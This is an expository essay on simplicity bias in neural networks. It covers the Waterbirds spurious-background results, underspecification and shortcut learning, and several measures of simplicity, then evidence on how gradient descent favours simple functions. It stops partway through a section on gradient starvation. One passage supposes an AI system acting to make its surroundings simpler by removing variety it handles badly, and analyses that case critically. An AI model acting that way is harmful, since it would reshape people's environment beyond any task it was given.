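# Simplicity bias in large neural networks and the risk of large-scale harm

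## The question and the background it needs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to select simpler functions among those that fit the data. It is one of the main explanations for why large neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots, do well on inputs that were not in their training data. It can also lead a network to rely on the wrong features of its input.

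Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a collection of images called Waterbirds for telling water birds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from land birds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, 95% of the water birds appeared in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the land birds in front of a forest, so only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a water bird on land. A standard image-recognition network trained on this set classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on new images. But it scored only 60.0% on the worst of the four pairings of bird and background, where a coin toss would score 50%, because it relied in good part on whether the background showed water. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that the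 pairing such networks fail on is the water bird on land.

The average hides this because Sagawa and colleagues weighted it by the training mix, in which the exceptions are rare. A rule that ignored the bird and used only the background would score 95% by that weighting. The reliance on background was even clearer in a shorter training run. After a single pass through the data, the network averaged 93.8% but got only 6.7% of the worst pairing right, which is close to what a pure background rule would give. The same kind of network reached 86.0% on its worst pairing when the researchers trained it to do well there and again stopped early, so the birds themselves were learnable. The researchers planted the misleading cue on purpose, so Waterbirds shows that a network can come to rely on such a cue, but not how often this happens in data where nobody planted one.

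Today's large models learn from far bigger and messier data. The question is whether the same tendency could give them hidden biases of this kind, and whether those biases could cause unintended harm on a large scale.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Pixels or words go in, a prediction comes out, and the parameters determine which prediction goes with which input. They usually start at random values. Training then compares the network's predictions with the right answers, and a loss function turns the comparison into a single number, lower for better predictions. For a task with two classes, write the right answer as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and the network's score for an input $x$ as $N(x)$. A common loss for that example is

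$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,N(x)}\right),$$

which is near zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows when the score is large and has the wrong one. The training loss is the average of this over all the examples.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. At each step it computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and moves them all slightly downhill. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the step as

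$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $\eta$ for the size of the step and $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss. The version in general use, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at a time. Nothing in the procedure mentions birds or water. Any setting of the parameters that makes the loss small will do.

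A network can reach a small training loss by memorising the examples, so engineers keep a random part of the data out of training and measure the network's accuracy on it afterwards, which is called a held-out test. A good score gives a fairly narrow guarantee. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a contract about average performance on future data from the same source as the training data. The guarantee does not cover distribution shift, where the data a model meets in use differ from its training data. The Waterbirds test images are an example, because they show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, unlike the skewed training images. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) points out that this changes the share of water birds as well as the link between bird and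 background. If the researchers had drawn their test images at random from the training pool and looked only at the overall score, they would have seen a very good classifier.

### One set of data, many solutions

Networks often have far more parameters than training examples, which lets them fit even labels that follow no pattern. In the best-known demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels on a standard collection of small images with random ones. SGD, with its settings unchanged, still fitted the training labels perfectly. The network was wrong on 90% of new images, the error rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

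*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains clearly why this bothered people. The classical account held that a model generalises when it belongs to a class of functions too limited to fit arbitrary data. A model from such a class would have made many training errors on the random labels, but the networks made almost none. An inability to memorise therefore cannot explain why they generalise when trained on real labels.

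A small example shows what is at stake in having so much room. Take three points on the straight line $y = x$, at $x = 0$, $1$ and $2$. The curve

$$y = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

passes through all three whatever the value of $c$. At $x = 3$ it gives $3 + 6c$, which can be any number at all. The data cannot settle the matter, and something else has to. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials in just this way: add to the loss a penalty $\gamma^j w_j^2$ on the coefficient $w_j$ of each power $x^j$, with $\gamma$ greater than 1, and high powers become expensive. In the three-point case a large $\gamma$ pushes $c$ close to zero and leaves very nearly the straight line. Curvier functions stay available if the data call for them.

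Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour one solution over another, apart from the data. Somebody wrote the preference into the polynomial, but neural networks appear to have one even when nobody writes one in. Vardi observes that most solutions that fit an oversized network's training data generalise badly, yet gradient methods tend to arrive at ones that generalise well, without any explicit penalty on complexity. *Deep learning* (2021), a statistical review of the field, describes training as seeming to break the tie among all the models that fit. Researchers disagree about how surprising this is. Wilson thinks it is hardly surprising, since decades-old theory covers it and quite ordinary models behave the same way.

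A problem is underspecified when many different solutions fit the training data about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, but their own definition is somewhat stricter, because the solutions must also do equally well on held-out data. The stricter definition is more useful for the largest models because it does not depend on counting parameters. Wilson remarks that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are in many cases not overparametrised, so we can't assume they have parameters to spare. The problems they are trained on might still be underspecified in the stricter sense, but someone has to show this.

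Underspecification allows networks to learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on held-out data, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests but fails when the data shift, because it relies on a cue other than the intended one. The intended rule still works after the shift. The shortcut's cue is typically a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that accompanies the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere, such as the water behind a gull.

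Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules would have worked on these pictures: go by the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by the position. The network went by position, and it did no better than chance once the experimenters mixed the positions up. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the rule people would consider right.

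The network in this experiment was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had its own separate connections. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors all over the image, so it could not have taken the position shortcut. How easy a rule is to learn therefore depends on the learner as well as on the rule. Geirhos and colleagues trace this ease of learning to the architecture, the loss function, the optimisation procedure and the training data, and any measure of simplicity has to take these into account.

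### The argument as four claims

The worry about large models is a chain of four claims.

1. Training favours simple solutions.
2. The simplest adequate solution is sometimes not the intended one.
3. Ordinary tests can miss this.
4. Wide deployment turns it into large-scale harm.

Each claim needs its own evidence, since any of them could be true while the next is false. Training might favour simple solutions, for example, but the simple solution might nearly always be the right one, and the bias is useful when it is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the outcome can depend on the amount of data. With few examples, a crude cue such as the background is accurate enough for the network to prefer it. With more examples, the network can come to prefer a robust rule that is more complicated but more accurate. With more still,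 it may learn intricate cues that are peculiar to its training environment, and in that range a preference for simplicity protects against error. They tested this on handwritten digits with artificial colours and watermarks, a very different setting from a language model, but the results are enough to show that a solution's simplicity doesn't determine whether it is wrong.

Testing might reveal a wrong rule, and the developers could then retrain the model. Or the rule might go undetected and matter very little. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *You Are What You Eat*. They point out that two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and conclude that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Their position paper proposes a mechanism by which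 training could settle on a simple and undesirable solution, but it does not measure harm.

A harmful shortcut also need not be caused by simplicity bias. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can go wrong. In the first, the misleading cue carries information that the intended features lack, so the model must use it to get the best possible score on the training data. Any method that maximizes accuracy will learn the cue, whether or not it favors simple rules. In the second, the intended rule would have scored just as well, but training produced a different one. Only the second kind of failure bears directly on how training selects among rules that score equally well, and records of failures in the field often don't show which kind occurred.

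D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. This should not happen if training always produced the single simplest rule. Simplicity bias is better thought of as making simpler rules more likely, with much still left to chance. This matters in practice for the fourth claim, because thousands of users of one model share whatever errors its training run happened to produce, while users of separately trained models may not share the same errors.

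### Two meanings of "a bias toward simple systems"

People sometimes describe the worry more broadly as a bias in AI toward simple systems, a phrase with two easily confused meanings. It can mean a preference for simple internal rules, which researchers have studied in depth. Marty and colleagues call this simplicity bias and define it as the tendency of methods such as SGD to find solutions that encode simple functions. The phrase can also mean a preference for a simpler world. An AI system with this preference would act to make its surroundings more uniform or more predictable, for instance by removing variety that it handles badly.

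A preference for simple internal rules does not by itself imply a preference for a simpler world. The bird classifier uses a crude rule but has no effect on the landscape. Even when a machine does act, we can infer little about its effects from how simple its rule is. A gardening robot with the rule "water everything" will produce an overgrown garden, while one with many detailed instructions may pave the yard.

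The two could be linked. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, those actions also shape the data it learns from. Such a system could in principle change its surroundings until its crude rule fits them. But simplicity bias would lead to this only if the system could change the conditions it will later meet, and if its training or its goal favoured changes that make those conditions simpler. Experiments on which features a classifier uses, such as the one with the birds, test neither premise.

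## What "simple" means for a neural network

To test whether training prefers simple rules, researchers need a way to tell which of two rules is simpler. Many measures exist, and most agree on easy cases, such as that a straight line is simpler than a wiggly one. They disagree on harder cases, so a claim about simplicity can be true on one measure and false on another.

### Short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of 128 digits that just repeats 01 has a short program, such as "print 01 sixty-four times". A string of 128 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string.

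Simplicity here is a property of the function a network computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies small networks that take seven binary digits (bits) and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so listing the output for each in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits that describes the function completely.

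The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for some function can express that function in one word. The usual reply is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language alters every length by at most a constant. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, doubts that we know when such constants are safe to ignore. If two rules differ by a few dozen bits and the translator takes thousands, changing the language could well reverse which rule is shorter.

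Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general, so researchers use a stand-in from file compression, Lempel-Ziv complexity. It splits a string into "words", reading from the left and closing each word as soon as it is a run of digits that has not occurred earlier. For a string of $n$ digits, Valle Pérez and colleagues use

$$K_{LZ} = \log_2(n)\,\frac{N_{\text{forward}} + N_{\text{backward}}}{2},$$

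where the two $N$s are the numbers of words in the string read forwards and backwards. The string 0101... splits into 0, 1 and one long remainder that only repeats what came before. That makes three words in either direction, and with 128 digits the score is $7 \times 3 = 21$.

How well a function's outputs compress depends on the order of the inputs. A function that copies its last input bit gives 0101... if the inputs are in numerical order, but a patternless column if they are scrambled. Valle Pérez and colleagues use numerical order and argue that the effect is then negligible. Compression also misses some regularities. A short program can generate the digits of π, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor shortens them no more than it would random digits.

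### The shape of the function

Other measures are based on how the output varies with the input, not on descriptions. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, so one can count the straight segments that make up their decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes). A line that separates two clouds of points counts as one segment, and a triangle that encloses a cloud counts as three. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, object that such counts depend on the architecture and are hard to estimate for large networks.

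Frequency measures how fast a function's output oscillates. The function $\sin(10x)$ oscillates ten times as often as $\sin(x)$, so it is less simple in this sense. In an image, low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies to fine detail. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured how sensitive CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, is to different frequencies. They blended one frequency band of an image into the same band of another image, left the other bands alone, and recorded how much the model's score changed. They then divided the sensitivity to low frequencies by the sensitivity to high ones. A larger ratio means a stronger simplicity bias.

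Polynomial degree is easiest to see in the three-point example from the previous section, where the straight line has degree 1 and the curves with an extra term have degree 3. A network is not a polynomial, and a polynomial in thousands of pixel values would have far too many terms to fit. Zhang and colleagues get round this by moving in a straight line from one data point to another and fitting a polynomial to the network's output along the way. If the fitted curve is a sum of standard polynomials $\phi_k$ of degree $k$ with coefficients $c_k$, its effective degree is

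$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_k |c_k|\,k.$$

They average this over many pairs of data points. A curve with coefficient 0.9 on degree 1 and 0.1 on degree 3 has an effective degree of $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$, while its ordinary degree is 3 no matter how small the cubic coefficient is. Doubling a network's outputs roughly doubles its effective degree, so a second version divides by the sum of the $|c_k|$. To check the measure, the researchers trained networks to reproduce known polynomials, from $x_3 + 2$ through $x_1x_2$ to products such as $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$, and effective degree ranked them in the right order.

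They also used it as a penalty in training. On a standard set of small photographs, the penalty raised a small image model's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8%. But it didn't help in a test they designed to make it fail. Each image in that test joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to identify the class. With or without the penalty, the model's accuracy was above 99.8%, but it fell to about 48% when the researchers randomised the digit. The model had ignored the vehicles, which a preference for low degree does not discourage.

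### The room around a solution

Parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and a network with a smaller norm counts as simpler. The norm is easy to compute, but it can change even when the network's function stays the same. For example, consider a unit that passes positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, the norm of the pair is about 1.4. If they are 10 and 0.1 instead, the unit computes the same function, but the norm is about 10.

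The local learning coefficient avoids this problem. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a solution at the bottom of a dip in the loss and ask how many nearby parameter settings are almost as good. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, then in the simplest case

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

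and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ the region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and halving the tolerance halves the region. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, $\lambda$ is 1/4, and halving the tolerance still leaves about 84% of the region. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, because the parameters need less precision: $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify them each time the tolerance halves. It depends on the data as well as the network, since the data determine the loss.

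In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is always $d/2$. In a neural network it can be much lower and can differ between solutions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a 2023 paper on a very small network, gives a $\lambda$ of 7 for a solution with five-sided geometry and 8.5 for a six-sided one. The six-sided solution constrains three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, but it has a lower loss, 0.048 compared with 0.069.

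Description length measures a model's simplicity and its fit to the data on the same scale. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) imagine a sender who transmits a model first and then the data, encoded with the model's help. For $n$ examples, the length of the model's description grows roughly as $\lambda \log n$, while the extra length caused by a worse fit grows in proportion to $n$. The simpler solution can therefore give the shorter total message when there are few examples, but the better-fitting one does when there are many. Marty and colleagues used the same trade-off to argue that the amount of data can determine which cue a network prefers.

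### Three senses, one of them empty

Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which notion they use, and he distinguishes three, including re-writing simplicity and parameter simplicity. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program that results from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity and also depends on the language chosen. Parameter simplicity is roughly the number of the network's own parameters that the algorithm takes up. Carlsmith prefers this notion because parameters are a resource that SGD has to work with, and an algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other tasks that improve performance. He leaves open how to measure it. The local learning coefficient is a plausible candidate, though it measures how precisely the parameters must be set rather than how many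 are in use.

In the trivial sense, calling one statement simpler than another only means that it is more probable before any evidence is seen. Suppose a murderer is equally likely to be any of a thousand townspeople, half of them men. "The murderer is a man" starts with a probability of one half, so one bit of evidence establishes it. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable at the start, so it needs more bits.

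If "simple" means "probable", the claim that training favours simple solutions is true of every possible procedure, so we learn nothing about gradient descent from it. For example, a procedure that always draws the most jagged curve it can through a set of points would have a simplicity bias, because jagged curves are its most probable output and therefore count as simple. A related claim that is informative is that gradient descent tends to end at functions that were already common among random parameter settings. But that claim is about how much the result of training depends on its starting point, and the common functions might still be jagged.

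The same circularity can arise in mathematical arguments. One theoretical argument for simplicity bias uses the Levin bound, which states that the probability that random parameters produce a function $f$ is at most about $2^{-K(f)+c}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is a constant. Carlsmith, who says he has not studied it in depth, suspects that the result may be close to vacuous, because for any set of probabilities one can design a code that gives likely outcomes short names, such as three bits for an outcome with probability 1/8. Likely functions would then have short descriptions whatever the probabilities were. He adds that Mingard, one of the researchers behind the experiments on this question, considers the bound non-trivial.

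The bound is more informative when the network architecture takes few bits to describe compared with the functions it can produce, and Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this holds for networks like theirs. But they also say that their version of the bound shows what form a bias would take and doesn't prove that one exists. Carlsmith finds the experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity more substantive. That measure isn't derived from the network's own probabilities, so the experiments could have counted against a simplicity bias.

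In their volume-based measure, Urdshals and colleagues deliberately give shorter codes to functions that fill more of the parameter space. If training picked parameters at random, a function's probability would equal its share of that space, so a preference for large volumes would be true by definition. Gradient descent does not pick at random, so whether it favors large-volume solutions is an empirical question.

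### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. A program can compute parity by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after division by two, and the program hardly gets longer as the number of bits grows. The table compares parity on seven-bit strings with a function that copies the last input bit.

| Measure | Copy the last bit | Parity of seven bits |
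|---|---|---|
| Program | one short line | one short line |
| Lempel-Ziv score | 21 | 91 |
| Share of single-bit changes that alter the output | 1/7 | 1 |
| Cases in the shortest "or" of "and"s | 1 | 64 |

The last row is based on another measure that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, which involves writing the function as a list of cases joined by "or", where each case is a set of bit values joined by "and". Seven-bit parity needs a separate case for each of the 64 inputs with an odd number of ones, because no two cases can be merged. If "exclusive or" is also allowed, six operations are enough. The Lempel-Ziv score reflects part of parity's pattern. For three bits, the table of outputs is 01101001, which splits into five words. Each further bit doubles the length of the table but adds only two words, at least up to seven bits, where there are 13.

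Measured by sensitivity, parity is as complex as a function can be, because changing any single input bit flips its output. In a truth table filled in by coin tosses, about half of these changes would flip the output. However, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a measure from earlier work on learning difficulty that adds the share of two-bit changes that alter the output to the share of single-bit changes that do. Changing two bits never alters parity's output, so parity scores $1 + 0$, the same total as the average coin-toss table at $0.5 + 0.5$.

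Parity of many bits is a standard hard case for networks trained by gradient descent. A network with one hidden layer can represent it by counting the ones, but learning it is hard because a network that uses all but one of the relevant bits still has only even odds of being right, so the slope of the loss gives training very little to follow. Parity is a counterexample to simplicity bias if "simple" means having a short program, but its difficulty is what the bias predicts if "simple" means insensitive to small changes in the input.

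### One property or several?

Carlsmith uses the term "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is an objective property that all the measures capture imperfectly. He does not want to assume this view, though he grants that different measures often lead to similar conclusions. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures on functions from their small networks and found that all of them correlated with one another. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that the choice of Lempel-Ziv is not fundamental, since other measures give similar results.

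This agreement covers only functions that came from random parameter settings of one small network, which are the functions such a network produces easily. A function like parity would seldom appear in this sample. Even within the sample, the measures differed in which regularities they detected, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world problems.

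At larger scale, Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters to coarser and coarser values until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with a higher local learning coefficient needed finer values, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training ($R^2 = 0.98$, excluding some stages from the fit). A close relation is unsurprising, because both quantities depend on how far the parameters can move from the solution without raising the loss much. The result is good evidence that estimates of the local learning coefficient work at this scale, but much weaker evidence that different measures of simplicity capture a single property.

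Measures with less in common can disagree about which network is simpler. Zhang and colleagues trained an image network under 27 different settings and compared each version's accuracy on training and test data. Versions with a larger gap between the two had a higher effective degree but tended to have a lower parameter norm. The researchers also followed a small network as it learned division modulo 97, a task on which networks first memorise the examples and only much later find the general rule. Effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked around the switch to the general rule and then fell, while the norm rose throughout. The general rule was therefore simpler than the memorised answers by effective degree but more complex by norm.

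Chang and colleagues found a similar split when they made one CLIP model's internal functions smoother in steps. Their frequency ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, but an older measure, the total change in output between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. They explain that total change depends on a function's scale as well as its complexity. For example, $10x$ changes ten times as much as $x$ but is no less simple. They assume that smoothing strengthens simplicity bias, so their test favours a measure that responds to smoothing. Zhang and colleagues take a similar risk when they judge effective degree largely by how well it predicts generalisation. A measure chosen for that reason can't also serve as independent evidence that simplicity makes networks generalise.

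The measures seem to capture several related properties rather than a single one. Anyone making a claim about simplicity bias therefore has to specify the measure, the language, input order or data it depends on, and the rival solutions being compared. For example, "The network relied on the water because water is simpler than birds" is not testable as stated. To test it, researchers could train one network to recognise the backgrounds and another to recognise the birds, compare the two on a measure such as effective degree, and only then check which cue a network relies on when both are available.

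## How training favours simple solutions

Training could reach simple solutions by at least three routes. Simple functions may take up more of the possible parameter settings, so that almost any search finds one. Gradient descent may learn simple patterns first and then receive too little signal to learn the rest. Engineers may also add a penalty that favours simple solutions. Researchers have evidence for all three, but they use different measures of simplicity, and most of their experiments involve networks far smaller than a modern language model.

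### Simple functions take up more room

Many parameter settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. In a machine whose parameters are 20 on-off switches, a function that needs five switches in particular positions, and works whatever the other 15 do, accounts for one setting in 32. A function that needs 15 switches in particular positions accounts for one in 32,768. Setting all the switches at random would produce the first function about a thousand times as often as the second.

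Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for this imbalance in their seven-bit networks, which had two hidden layers of 40 units and could compute nearly all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, so the most common one alone came from about 1% of all settings. If every function had been equally likely, the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv scores. The researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion can show only about ten of these. They extrapolated the rest by assuming that the curve continues.

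Valle Pérez and colleagues also gave random parameters to a convolutional network and had it label 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Labellings with fewer decision boundaries near the images were again more probable. To extend this result from random networks to trained ones, they assume that SGD is about equally likely to reach any of the parameter settings that fit the training data.

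Their experiments also had no way to reduce the bias and see whether generalisation suffered. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found one in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of their 2023 paper. Their method depends on the activation function, the fixed rule that each unit applies to its summed input. With the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the size of the random starting weights hardly affects the bias. It has a large effect with tanh, an S-shaped curve that squashes its input to between −1 and 1. When the weights have a standard deviation of 1, a tanh network behaves much like a ReLU one. At a standard deviation of 8, it is in what physicists call the chaotic regime, where tiny differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its preference for simple functions is weaker.

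The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, the ordinary network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually learned a more complex one. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and on the most complex ones both networks did badly.

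The chaotic network still had a strong simplicity bias. By the researchers' estimate, its simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function. This was not enough because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each one falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$, the total probability of getting some function of complexity $K$ goes as

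$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what the researchers saw in the ordinary network. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a level 100 bits higher is about a million times more likely in total, even though each function at that level is much less likely than each function at the lower level. A simplicity bias therefore makes simple solutions likely overall only if it is strong enough to offset the number of complex alternatives.

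The training data then narrow the choice. A function that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 64$, this is about 1 in 850. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this factor by the probabilities from random networks to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. The predictions matched the main features of what SGD found for both networks and several targets. Larger starting weights also change how a network trains, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the bias, but the match is good evidence that the bias explains much of the difference. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, larger starting weights were again associated with worse generalisation, though the researchers could not calculate the full prediction for networks that large.

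### Random search against gradient descent

If volume explained everything, a random setting that fits the training data should do as well on new data as one found by gradient descent. Two groups tested this and got opposite results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the negative result came from experiments with at most 32 training examples and the positive one from much larger training sets, so they tested sizes in between.

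Guessing settings until one fits 600 images would take far too long, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It changes a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to accept a move to any combination of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They calculated how many settings have each combination from the corrections needed to even out the visits. To make the counting possible, they restricted every weight to +1 or −1. The table gives results for the basic network on images of handwritten digits and of clothes, with ten classes each. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image.

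| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothes, random | Clothes, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

A typical random fit to 600 digits gets 75% of new digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. Since no optimiser was involved, most of its ability to generalise must come from the architecture and the data. But gradient descent does better in every row. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. For digits, it falls from 30 percentage points with 30 training examples to 13.5 with 600. Part of this is unavoidable as both scores approach 100%. The random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600. For clothes, the ratio fell from about 1.7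 to 1.4.

These figures are evidence against the assumption that training is nearly the same as random sampling. Mingard and colleagues defend it with a 2021 comparison in which SGD and random sampling gave similar probabilities to the functions they found. Pakman and colleagues reply that the argument behind that comparison needs strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. But their own networks are also unusual, with two-valued weights and at most about 152,000 parameters. They sorted the settings by test accuracy, not simplicity, so the experiment shows that gradient descent adds something useful, but not that this is a further preference for simple functions.

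### Simple patterns come first

Gradient descent also learns simpler patterns before more complex ones. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured simplicity by the order of the statistics a network uses. For images, first-order statistics are the average values of the pixels, second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics involve larger groups.

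Their first test altered the low-order statistics of an image and left the rest as intact as possible. A Pekinese dog with the pixel values of a typical goldfish picture is still plainly a dog, with slightly redder fur, so a network that recognises dogs should almost never call it a goldfish. But early in training, image networks often labelled the edited pictures as the class whose statistics had been used. One type of network did so for over 40% of CIFAR-10 images after 1,024 training steps, four times the rate expected from random guessing. The effect faded with further training, and by the end the rate was often below chance.

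The second test kept only the low-order statistics and randomised everything else. The resulting CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, yet networks early in training assigned many of them to the class whose statistics they shared. On some datasets, networks were temporarily more accurate on images made of independently drawn pixels than on real images.

A Taylor expansion suggests why this happens. For a single input value $x$ with mean $\mu$, the average loss is

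$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

The divisors grow very quickly, so at the start of training the mean and variance should account for most of the loss that the network can remove. Belrose and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not proof, because it assumes that an untrained network's derivatives are well behaved.

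They found the same order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For these models, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) and of adjacent pairs. The researchers generated two kinds of nonsense text, one matching the single-token frequencies and the other matching the pair frequencies, but both otherwise random. They then measured how well each model predicted the text at different points in training. The models' predictions peaked first on the single-token text and then on the pair text, both within the first few hundred steps. The predictions got worse as the models learned richer patterns, but later improved again. The researchers suspect that by then the models could recognise the kind of nonsense from the earlier part of a passage.

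In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove something similar for a small network with one hidden layer and starting weights near zero. At first the network's outputs are also near zero, so the hidden units barely affect one another. Each unit turns towards a direction in which its response correlates with the labels, and the units pointing in the directions with the strongest correlation grow fastest.

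The growth is exponential, so small differences in growth rate become large differences in size. Suppose one unit grows at a rate of 1 and another at 0.8. When the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second is about six times smaller, and by the time the first has grown a hundred-million-fold, the second is about 40 times smaller. The smaller the starting weights, the longer this phase lasts and the fewer units matter by the end of it. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the surviving units cluster in a few directions that depend on the data and not on the number of units. Early in training, a network with thousands of hidden units therefore behaves like one with a handful. They also show that the bias can become extreme late in training, but only for data with a particular crosswise pattern and under an assumption that they checked by experiment.

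Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how deeper ReLU networks first move away from zero. A network with tiny weights begins near a saddle, where the loss is almost flat, and stays there until it moves in a direction that lowers the loss. Along the fastest such direction, the later layers are nearly rank one, meaning that each passes on little more than a single number per input. This guarantee strengthens as the fourth root of a layer's position, so it is only twice as strong at layer 32 as at layer 2. Bantzis and colleagues have proved only this first step, but they conjecture that training then moves through a series of saddles, each allowing the layers to pass on a little more, until the network fits the data. If so, training would stop at roughly the simplest function that fits well enough.

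### Gradient starvation

An early preference for simple patterns would be harmless if the network went on to learn everything else. With the usual loss for classification, there is a reason it might not. Write $m = y\,N(x)$ for the margin by which the network gets an example right. The loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ has a slope of size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

and this determines how strongly the example affects the next step. At $m = 0$ the slope is 0.5, but at $m = 5$ it is about 0.007, some 75 times smaller. If the water behind a gull is enough to bring the margin to 5, the photograph contributes almost nothing further to learning about gulls.

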